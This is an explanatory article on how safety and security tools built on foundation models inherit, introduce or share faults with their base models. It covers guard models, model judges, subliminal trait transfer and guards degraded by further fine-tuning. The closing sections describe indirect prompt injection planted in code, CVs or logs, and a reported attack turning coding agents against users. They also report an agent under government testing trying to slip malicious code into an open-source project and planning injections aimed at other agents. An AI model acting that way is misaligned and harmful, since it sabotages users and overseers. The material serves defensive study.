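# Inherited vulnerabilities in safety and security tools built on foundation models

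## What are these tools, and what is an inherited weakness?

Organisations that run AI systems, or that write and defend software, now use language models for much of their checking. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. One model may screen the messages sent to a chatbot, while another grades the chatbot's answers in a safety test or checks source code for flaws. Developers usually build these checkers by adapting a large general-purpose model rather than training one from scratch. A fault in the original model can survive the adaptation, and is then called an inherited weakness.

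### From foundation model to tool

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term foundation model for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included two language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are later families of foundation models, and many safety tools are built on one of them. The foundation model that a tool is built on is called its base model.

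The cheapest way to make a tool is to prompt the base model. The developer writes an instruction, such as "label this message safe or unsafe under the following rules", and sends it to the model with every item. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the tool has whatever weaknesses the base model has at that task. The wording of the instruction can also affect accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-3 classified film reviews with different accuracy under two phrasings of nearly the same question.

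With fine-tuning, the developer goes further and continues training the model on examples of the task, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. This extra training is usually small compared with the original training, so the 2021 report predicted that the base model would determine much of what users of the finished tool experience.

A developer can also train a second model on examples that the first one wrote or labeled. The second model can then inherit the first one's faults, even if the two share no parameters, because any wrong labels become part of its training data.

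Real tools mix these methods. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a content filter built by fine-tuning two small Qwen3.5 models on about 1.26 million records, much of it synthetic text that a pipeline generated from a written set of safety rules. Astroware acknowledges a known fault of model-written examples: they tend to be clean and uniform in style, so a classifier can score well on them and then do worse on what real users type. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to validate a tool and the data it receives in use. To address it, Astroware modeled the style of its synthetic prompts on real collections of text.

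### Four kinds of tool

A guard model labels the inputs or outputs of another model as safe or unsafe. A bank might put one in front of its customer chatbot to block requests for help with money laundering. Some guards use finer labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one with a third category, "controversial", for material that one organisation's policy would allow and another's would forbid. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the hard cases lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a fraudster and a fraud victim may use the same vocabulary.

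A model judge is a language model that scores or classifies another model's output in an evaluation. For example, a firm that sells a homework tutor might want to know whether the new version gives more correct answers than the old one. It could pay teachers to mark ten thousand answers or have a model mark them overnight. Many evaluators choose the model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that these evaluators commonly publish the raw fraction of answers the judge accepted, without adjusting for the judge's mistakes.

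A security agent is a language model that reviews code, searches for flaws or triages alerts, using tools that let it do things such as open files or query logs. In a hospital's IT department, it might sort the night's four hundred alerts and put the few that need a person's attention at the top. Much of what it reads comes from outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection, where a model treats text in its input data as an instruction.

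An automated auditor designs and runs tests on another model. Before an airline puts a booking assistant online, for example, an auditor might pose as several thousand difficult customers and keep the conversations in which the assistant broke its rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with using one model to elicit harmful behaviour from another at scale. An auditor often passes its transcripts to a model judge, so a single audit may involve two tools, each with its own base model.

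### Inherited, introduced and shared faults

People tend to call any mistake that a model-based checker makes "inherited", but the word covers three different things. An invented example shows how they differ.

A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It also runs a filter, which it fine-tuned from a base model, to label every customer message and every reply. At the end of the month, the chain's pharmacists read the log and find that the filter made three mistakes.

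A customer asked in Welsh how to get a prescription drug without a prescription. The filter labelled the request safe, though the chatbot declined it and no harm resulted. When the pharmacists gave the same message to the original base model and instructed it to classify it, the base model also labelled it safe. The base model already handled Welsh badly before the pharmacy chain built the filter from it. This is an inherited weakness, a fault in the base model that is still present in the tool.

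The filter had also blocked a good reply that told a parent whom to call about a suspected overdose. The base model classifies this reply correctly. The pharmacists look at the training examples and find that nearly every one containing the word "overdose" was labeled "unsafe", so the filter learned to react to the word. This is an introduced weakness, a fault that arose while the chain was adapting the base model into the tool.

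In the last case, the chatbot had wrongly told someone that two medicines were safe to take together. The claim is outdated but still appears all over the web. Both models had learned it there, so the filter let the reply through. This is a shared error, meaning that two models make the same mistake on the same item, so checking one against the other doesn't reveal it.

The categories overlap. Comparing a tool with its base model shows whether a fault was inherited or introduced, while comparing it with the model it checks shows whether the two share the error. If the base model also accepts the false claim about the two medicines, the filter's mistake is both inherited and shared. Different faults also need different repairs. More careful training examples would fix the problem with "overdose" but might do nothing for Welsh. Swapping the base model might fix the Welsh problem but leave the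 medicines error, if the new base model learned from the same web pages.

Researchers have measured these faults in real systems. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialised for security work, with the Llama model it was built on, at telling malicious scripts from harmless ones. The specialised model inherited the internal pathway that carries the verdict from Llama, but it missed some disguised malicious scripts that Llama caught. It was more accurate than Llama on ordinary scripts, so a standard test would have shown only the improvement. The study covers one pair of models and one scripting language, but the two models have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the differences between them.

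The evidence on shared errors covers many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a third. The figure was 97% for two Meta models, one of which apparently builds on the other. It was above 99% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between those two. A common base model is therefore one source of shared errors, and an evaluator cannot rule them out just because two models have different labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

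### Monoculture

The worry about many systems with one flaw is older than foundation models. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied it to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Computers that run the same software have the same vulnerabilities, so a worm that can enter one can enter nearly all of them; the Slammer and Nimda worms had recently spread in just this way. The seven security specialists borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where a single blight can destroy a region that grows a single crop. Their most useful point concerned redundancy. A spare machine protects against random breakdowns, as a backup generator does, but it gives no protection against a flaw that the spare has too. Only a different kind of machine does that. (Their publisher was a trade association that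 had pressed regulators to act against Microsoft, though the specialists reached their conclusions independently and the reasoning about redundancy does not depend on who the monopolist is.)

Bommasani and colleagues applied the argument to AI in 2021. Almost all of the best language-processing systems at the time were adapted from a handful of models, a consolidation they called homogenization. An improvement to one of those models could benefit every system built on it, but a defect would pass to "all the adapted models downstream". They thought this consolidation was risky because a foundation model's abilities emerge from training and nobody designs them one by one. Its failures are therefore hard to predict, and developers may be spreading defects that no one has yet found.

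The same report also offers the best counterargument to its warning. It compares a foundation model to an operating system, which is a single point of failure but also what the report calls a choke point, where one repair protects every application built on it. A large provider can spend far more on security than the maker of any one filter can, and there is some evidence that a model's resistance to attack survives adaptation. Relying on a few base models increases both the harm from their flaws and the benefit from their strengths.

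Guard models cluster in this way. The lists of guards in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, and *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on another guard, show that Meta's Llama Guard series follows the Llama models version by version, Alibaba's Octopus is built on Qwen2.5, and at least one of the Granite Guardian models is built on a general Granite model. There are exceptions, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2, which despite its name is built on a small model called mDeBERTa. Different kinds of tools can also share a base model. Llama 3.1 8B is the base of both Llama Guard 3, a content filter, and the security model that Fetterman studied.

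Copies of Windows were identical, but two tools adapted from the same base model are not. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how much the failures of related systems overlap. They divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independence predicts that both will fail the same 1%; if both actually fail the same 5%, the ratio is 5. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often than independence predicts. Results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed, which surprised the researchers, and depended on how the model was adapted. Training only a small classifier on top of an unchanged model left the failures more alike than fine-tuning did. The two foundation models tested, CLIP and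 RoBERTa, are small by present standards, but the result counts against the strongest form of the 2021 claim. The degree of inheritance varies, so it has to be measured for each tool.

Most research on algorithmic monoculture concerns decisions about people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal work to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off, because all its users fail together. In hiring, such shared failures harm the applicant whom every firm rejects, while in checking they let a mistake go unnoticed, which can happen with only two systems.

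### The basic measures

Suppose the pharmacists label 1,000 of the chatbot's replies by hand and compare their labels with the filter's. Their labels serve as the ground truth, the answers that an evaluation treats as correct.

| | Filter flagged | Filter passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that the filter flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes (855 of 900, or 95%). Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe (80 of 125, or 64%).

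Precision depends heavily on how common the harmful material is. If only 100 replies in 10,000 were unsafe, the same filter would still catch 80 of them, but it would also flag 495 safe ones, and its precision would fall to about 14%. Precision measured on a test set full of harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision at a help desk where few replies are unsafe.

Many reports give error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller model has an average false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% over seven benchmarks, which correspond to a specificity of 95.7% and a sensitivity of 90.5%. The company examined the remaining failures and attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. Measured error rates depend on how accurately people or procedures label the test data.

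Attack success rate is the share of test attempts that an evaluator counts as having drawn harmful output from a model. Studies differ in what they count: some score each attempt, while others record a success if any of many attempts at the same request works, and the two kinds of rate are not comparable. The counting itself usually falls to a judge. If the 1,000 replies in the table were answers to test attempts, the true rate would be 10%, but with the filter as judge the measured rate would be 12.5%, since the filter flagged 125. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation:

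expected measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With the numbers from the table, that is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125.

In their worked example, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured success rates are 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. Lee and colleagues find the same kind of distortion when a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above that. An evaluator who knows only a judge's overall accuracy cannot tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

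## What does a guard model keep from its base model?

A guard model begins as an exact copy of its base model. Fine-tuning then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it answers one narrow question about each message. Anything this training doesn't change stays in the guard.

### How a general model becomes a guard

Developers usually build a guard model from a chat model. The chat model's makers first trained it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to follow instructions. The guard's developer writes a safety policy that lists the kinds of content to catch, gathers example messages, and has people or other models label each message under that policy.

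Every training example puts an instruction, the policy and the message into the same template. The model learns to continue the template with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The number of training examples varies widely. *TRACE* lists 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma guards and 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard.

Some developers update all the weights. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

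W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a table of original weights. B and A are two much thinner tables that are filled in during training, r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a width of 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers and leaves the nearly 17 million original weights unchanged. A guard model trained this way keeps the whole base model and adds a small set of corrections to it.

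The finished guard works the way the base model did, by giving every word in its vocabulary a score for coming next. To get a probability, an evaluator compares the scores of the label words alone, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain:

P(unsafe) = exp(score of "unsafe") / [exp(score of "safe") + exp(score of "unsafe")]

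If "unsafe" scores 3 and "safe" scores 1, the guard assigns an 88% probability to the message being unsafe. The calculation ignores all other words, but the guard can still produce them, because it is still a chat model and its strong tendency to reply in one word can fail.

### What passes through the weights

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks, rather than as guards, and found that these models inherit vulnerabilities from their pretrained base models.

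A clean test of inheritance would keep the training data fixed and change only the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Like guard models, reward models are general models further trained to judge text.

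Christian and colleagues first examined ten published reward models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", while models based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma models themselves showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any reward training.

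The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed the same. Training on about 100,000 preferences or more brought the Llama and Gemma versions close together, but a version based on Qwen still differed from both.

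These results concern preferences between single words, such as "freedom" over "love", which are very different from missing a threat. But they do show that a base model can influence a judge in ways that identical training doesn't remove, and that this influence shrinks with more data. Early guards were trained on little data. ShieldGemma used 10,500 examples and *TRACE* lists 13,997 for the first Llama Guard, both far below 100,000. That threshold may not apply to guards, because they learn from labelled messages rather than preferences between two answers, but one would expect the base model's influence to be strongest in guards trained on little data.

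### Overconfidence in the guards of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve public datasets in 2024, and asked whether the guards' confidence meant anything. A well-calibrated guard is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure this, the researchers sorted predictions into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

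If a guard labels 1,000 messages, always with 95% confidence, and gets 800 right, the error is 15 percentage points.

None of the nine guards was well calibrated. The lowest average calibration error for user messages was 14.4%, from WildGuard, a guard made by the research institute Ai2. For chatbot replies it was 11.4%, from a guard called MD-Judge. Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On a set of adversarial messages, WildGuard had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. An operator who wanted to send only the doubtful cases to a person would have had trouble identifying them from the guards' confidence scores.

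Liu and colleagues gave guard models a message that consisted of a single space. Llama Guard 2 was 98.9% confident that it was safe, which is reasonable. The first Llama Guard was 75.5% confident, but its confidence in "safe" dropped to 18.2% when the researchers replaced the space with the word "unsafe", although the word describes no danger. General language models were already known to lean towards particular answers because of incidental wording in their instructions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this tendency persists in guards after fine-tuning. It is therefore a good candidate for an inherited weakness, and running the same test on the base models would show whether it is one.

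Simple corrections helped a little, but none worked for every guard. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on separate data cut the first Llama Guard's average error on replies from 22.7% to 19.4%. All nine guards are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the guards that developers choose today.

### What passes through model-written training data

A guard model can pick up faults from a model that wrote its training data, most obviously through wrong labels, which a careful reader can find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that faults can also be passed on in a way no reader would notice, which they called subliminal learning.

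In the procedure Nief and colleagues describe, a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then writes continuations of number sequences. A filter removes any continuation that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model is trained on the remaining continuations, but not on the instruction about cats. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student is more likely to answer "cat".

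According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student picks up the trait as long as it shares a base model with the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) explains Cloud and colleagues' reasoning. Two copies of one base model start from identical weights, so if the teacher's weights have shifted slightly, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to shift the student's weights in a similar direction. If the student starts from different weights, there is no particular reason to expect them to shift the same way.

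Later experiments suggest that subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but doesn't strictly require it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found transfer between models without chat training that shared neither starting weights nor architecture.

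*Beyond Owls* (2026) used training data closer to ordinary practice than number sequences. Its teacher, a Qwen model with extra training in counting letters, wrote normal answers to general requests. A second copy of the original Qwen model trained on those answers and became better at counting letters, while a control copy trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at 26.6% accuracy. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

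Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and mostly disappeared when the student's standing instruction in testing differed from the one in training. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers under the instruction it had trained with, but in only 12.9% when the instruction was blank. But a guard normally sees the same template in use as in training, so sensitivity to the template gives it little protection.

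Checking a student model only for its teacher's fault may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, then measured how the student's preferences for all 30 changed. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other preference rose more than the one the teacher had been given. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

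All this research is about cats, colours and letter counting, so whether a safety blind spot can pass from a labelling model to a guard in this way is still an open question. A guard that learns to write "safe" or "unsafe" has very little of the teacher's text to imitate, while one that learns to write explanations has much more. Liu and colleagues note that Llama Guard's training data included replies from Meta's own Llama models. The guard learned to label those replies, whereas the student in the subliminal learning experiments learned to produce the teacher's text.

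### Do some base models make better guards?

*TRACE*, published in August 2026, compares how well 18 guards judge users' prompts, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the final reply. It concludes that guards from the Qwen family generally do better than guards of similar size from other families. The scores below are F1 scores in percent.

| Guard | Base model | Training examples | Prompts | Reasoning | Replies |
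| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 | 10,500 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | not given | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | Mistral v0.3 | 86,759 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| NemotronGuard 8B | Llama 3.1 | 514,617 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard 8B | Qwen2.5 | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
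| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen3 | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

The Qwen guards in the table rank highest on replies. They also had the most training data among the guards whose data is known, and they came out in 2025 or 2026, while ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 date from 2024. The ranking therefore can't separate the effects of model family, training and age.

Llama Guard 3 and Nvidia's NemotronGuard allow a better comparison, because both come from Llama 3.1 and are the same size. NemotronGuard scores 13 points higher on prompts and about 15 points higher on the other two tasks. On prompts it is only about two points behind Qwen3Guard. The developer's work after choosing Llama 3.1 made more difference here than the choice between Llama and Qwen. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard also share a base model, from the Qwen family. They tie on prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard is more than eight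 points better at judging reasoning. *TRACE* suggests that YuFeng-XGuard's larger training set may be responsible, and that data quality and labelling could be too.

The benchmark's construction could also favour Qwen. Three models, including Qwen3.5-Plus, labelled the material by majority vote. If Qwen3.5-Plus labels borderline cases the way other Qwen models do, some of those labels became the ground truth. Octopus, another Qwen guard in the comparison, was trained on the dataset that supplied the benchmark's unsafe prompts.

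*TRACE* also roughly tests whether a guard overlooks faults in text from its own model family. Qwen models wrote some of the reasoning and replies, and Gemma models wrote the rest. Qwen3Guard 8B scored almost the same on both, with 83.7% on Qwen's replies and 83.6% on Gemma's. ShieldGemma 9B scored lower on Gemma's replies (51.2%) than on Qwen's (62.0%). But Llama Guard 2, which has no connection to Gemma, showed a similar drop, so Gemma's replies may have been harder for older guards to judge.

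### Inheritance or overfitting?

A guard may do well in tests and badly in use because it has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. This weakness is introduced rather than inherited. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for overfitting in ten guards using 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Each guard received each prompt once, and a program sorted its output into "refuse" or "allow".

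Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate guard overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest fall, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young recommends judging guards by how well they hold up on new prompts rather than by overall accuracy.

That recommendation needs care, because the public and new prompts differ in more than age. Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labels everything safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, solely because the share of harmless prompts is smaller. It would be fairer to compare scores on the harmful prompts alone. These can be estimated from Young's published totals, assuming each guard was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

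| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

On this measure, Qwen3Guard still falls, by slightly more. Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall nearly disappears, because most of it came from the change in the mix of prompts.

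The table also shows why a weak guard can have a small gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so its score had little room to fall. A guard that guessed at random would have no gap at all. Even after its score fell, Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked or failed to label about 9% of harmless prompts, against 34% for the Granite model. An operator needs to know the error rates on both harmful and harmless prompts to interpret a small gap.

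Qwen3Guard's score may have fallen because the guard was trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. The new prompts may also be harder or different in kind, and Young wrote them expecting some styles to get past the guards. Young acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations. *TRACE* reports a score of 88.4% for Qwen3Guard on prompts from two other datasets, so its ability isn't confined to the sets Young used. Those datasets were also public, however, so this doesn't rule out memorisation. The fall alone doesn't show that the guard inherited a weakness from Qwen3. Showing that would require running the original Qwen3 model on the same 145 prompts.

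The labels raise a separate problem, which most affects the guards with very low detection. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts, and a community version of the first Llama Guard caught 4.5%. Young's examples of prompts that a guard should refuse include a question about which household chemicals one should never mix and a request for a late refund after a death in the family. Llama Guard checks whether a message falls under a list of dangers, and the refund request is hard to place on any such list. If Llama Guard passes it, the study counts this as a miss, although the guard may have applied its own policy correctly. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may still have been applying a different policy from the guard's.

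Results elsewhere also suggest that the labels matter. In Young's test, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 beat the 8B version, and the small ShieldGemma beat the large one. Young suggested that smaller guards may therefore generalise better. In *TRACE*, the larger version of each model scores higher, by 25 points for Llama Guard 3 on prompts and by 11 for ShieldGemma.

The strongest hint of inheritance in Young's study is that two guards sometimes answered a message instead of labelling it. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6% of its outputs, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers supplied the harmful content that the prompt had asked for. Others were harmless but useless. For example, when asked how a company verifies payments, the Granite model described a verification process. Young attributes these answers to the guards falling back on the behaviour of the chat models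 they came from. This is plausible, since learning to label messages would not teach a guard to chat. The rates come from a program that looked for long, conversational outputs, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

The same failure affects how to interpret the result for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the guard with the smallest gap. The guard correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, wrongly passed 12.5%, and gave no verdict that the program could read for the rest, more than a third. If an operator blocked every message without a clear verdict, the guard would be much safer than its score suggests, but it would also block more customers.

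Young also varied the instruction that accompanied each prompt. General models such as GPT-3 are sensitive to such changes. Across seven versions, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard 8B's stayed within one percentage point. Training can evidently remove this sensitivity, but some guards still have it.

### When further training undoes the guard

An organisation that downloads a guard may fine-tune it again for its own field. The guard then becomes a base model, and the new version may lose what made the guard useful. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general requests and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for refusal words.

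| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The separation score measures how distinctly the guard represents harmful and harmless prompts internally. The guard turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. In a working guard, harmful prompts form one cloud of points and harmless prompts form another. The score is the distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the sum of their spreads. A high score means the clouds are easy to tell apart, and a score of zero means their centres coincide.

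Hossain and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment, which compares which of 64 prompts the guard treats as similar before and after the extra training. A value of 1 means the pattern is unchanged, and 0 means none of it remains. Granite Guardian scored 0, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both scored 0.83.

The exact zeros in Granite Guardian's collapse are a reason for caution. If the distance between the two centres is zero, the model has probably stopped distinguishing prompts of any kind. Harmless training might cause that, but so might a numerical fault, and repeating the run would show which. Of the other two guards, WildGuard refused less although its separation score rose slightly, and Llama Guard 3 refused more although its score fell. The researchers argue that internal structure predicts a guard's behaviour better than the distance its internal numbers have moved, but three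 guards that each behaved differently are weak evidence for that.

The test also used only 20 prompts, so each one moves the rate by five points, and Llama Guard's rise from 5% to 15% comes from two prompts. Counting refusals is also an odd way to test a guard, whose job is to write a label. Before any extra training, 18 of Llama Guard 3's 20 outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying, which suggests that the search for refusal words wasn't measuring its normal work.

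A larger test on WildGuard is more convincing. After the Alpaca training, the attack success rate on harmful prompts from four public benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with an increase on every benchmark. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, so the figures include its mistakes. They also measure the text WildGuard wrote, not how well it labelled messages from others.

Because the experiment used Alpaca, it is good evidence that general chat data can damage a guard, but weaker evidence about careful specialisation. A hospital that wanted a guard for medical conversations would probably train it on labelled medical messages. Alpaca has no safety labels, and training on it teaches a model to answer whatever it receives, which is the behaviour that guard training had suppressed. The result also fits Young's observation that some guards revert to answering without any further training.

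Hossain and colleagues prevented much of the damage by adding a training penalty that discouraged changes to the parts of the model that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With the penalty, Granite Guardian still refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any extra training. WildGuard got worse in one category, physical harm, where the rate rose from 0% to 10%. The researchers attribute this to too few examples of physical harm in the small set of prompts they used to define the penalty.

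## What happens when a security agent reads an attacker's text?

Developers train a guard model for one narrow job, but a security agent has to read code, run programs and explain what it found, so it usually keeps far more of its base model. Claude Security, which scans companies' code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on the general-purpose model Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. If Mythos 5.1 handles hostile text badly, Claude Security probably does too.

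### Why security work is a hard case

Suppose a museum's web team wants to add a free mapping library to its site and asks an agent to check the code first. If the library's author is a criminal, everything the agent reads was written by someone who wants it to judge the code safe. The same problem arises when an agent reads server logs, which contain text sent by visitors, or a suspicious attachment, which comes from someone who wants it opened. Security agents look for hostile text as part of their job, whereas an AI homework tutor may go months without encountering any.

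An attacker attempts indirect prompt injection by planting text for an agent to find, without ever talking to the agent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from the testing company Gray Swan, several AI developers and two government institutes, name emails, documents and code repositories as sources of this risk.

The attacker could also be another AI agent. In July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Its plans included a prompt injection aimed at other coding agents. The programmer Simon Willison described the incident on his blog.

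A successful injection can corrupt the agent's verdict, so that the museum installs a dangerous library that the agent reported as safe. It can also make the agent take actions, and the harm then depends on the agent's permissions.

### One stream of text

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem. Many websites pass what a visitor types to a database, and on a badly built site a visitor could type a command that the database would carry out. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. They prevent it by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

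A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the material under review as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. In one of his examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and the model may obey an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV.

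Developers mark the source of each piece of text and train models to put the user's instructions above anything in the data. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but sees them as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Willison points to research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models do not reliably use such markers to tell trusted text from untrusted text.

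The missing boundary between instructions and data is an inherited weakness in the strict sense, because the base model lacks that boundary and telling it to act as a security reviewer doesn't add one. Every current language model has this weakness, but models differ greatly in how often they follow instructions in text they should only be reading.

### The AI Now finding

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, reported that an attacker could turn two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against users who asked them to review third-party code for security. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* lists the models tested as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all running in modes that approve the agent's commands automatically.

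The attack needed no changes from one model to the next. Roey Eliyahu, head of Salt Security, told ITPro that this points to "a structural property of how these agents work" rather than a bug that a vendor can patch. Three of the four models came from one company, but the result still fits David C's explanation, which applies to all of them. The proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against other models or other code.

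The AI Now Institute argues that developers cannot fix the flaw within the model, because the design of language models prevents them from distinguishing untrusted data from safe instructions. It also doubts that human approval would help, because people who have to approve many commands under time pressure come to trust the machine and stop reading the commands. It therefore considers such agents unfit for cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

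More generally, it recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems or inform security decisions. The last condition covers most of what security agents are for. It would rule out even an agent that can only write a report, if someone relies on the report to decide whether code is safe.

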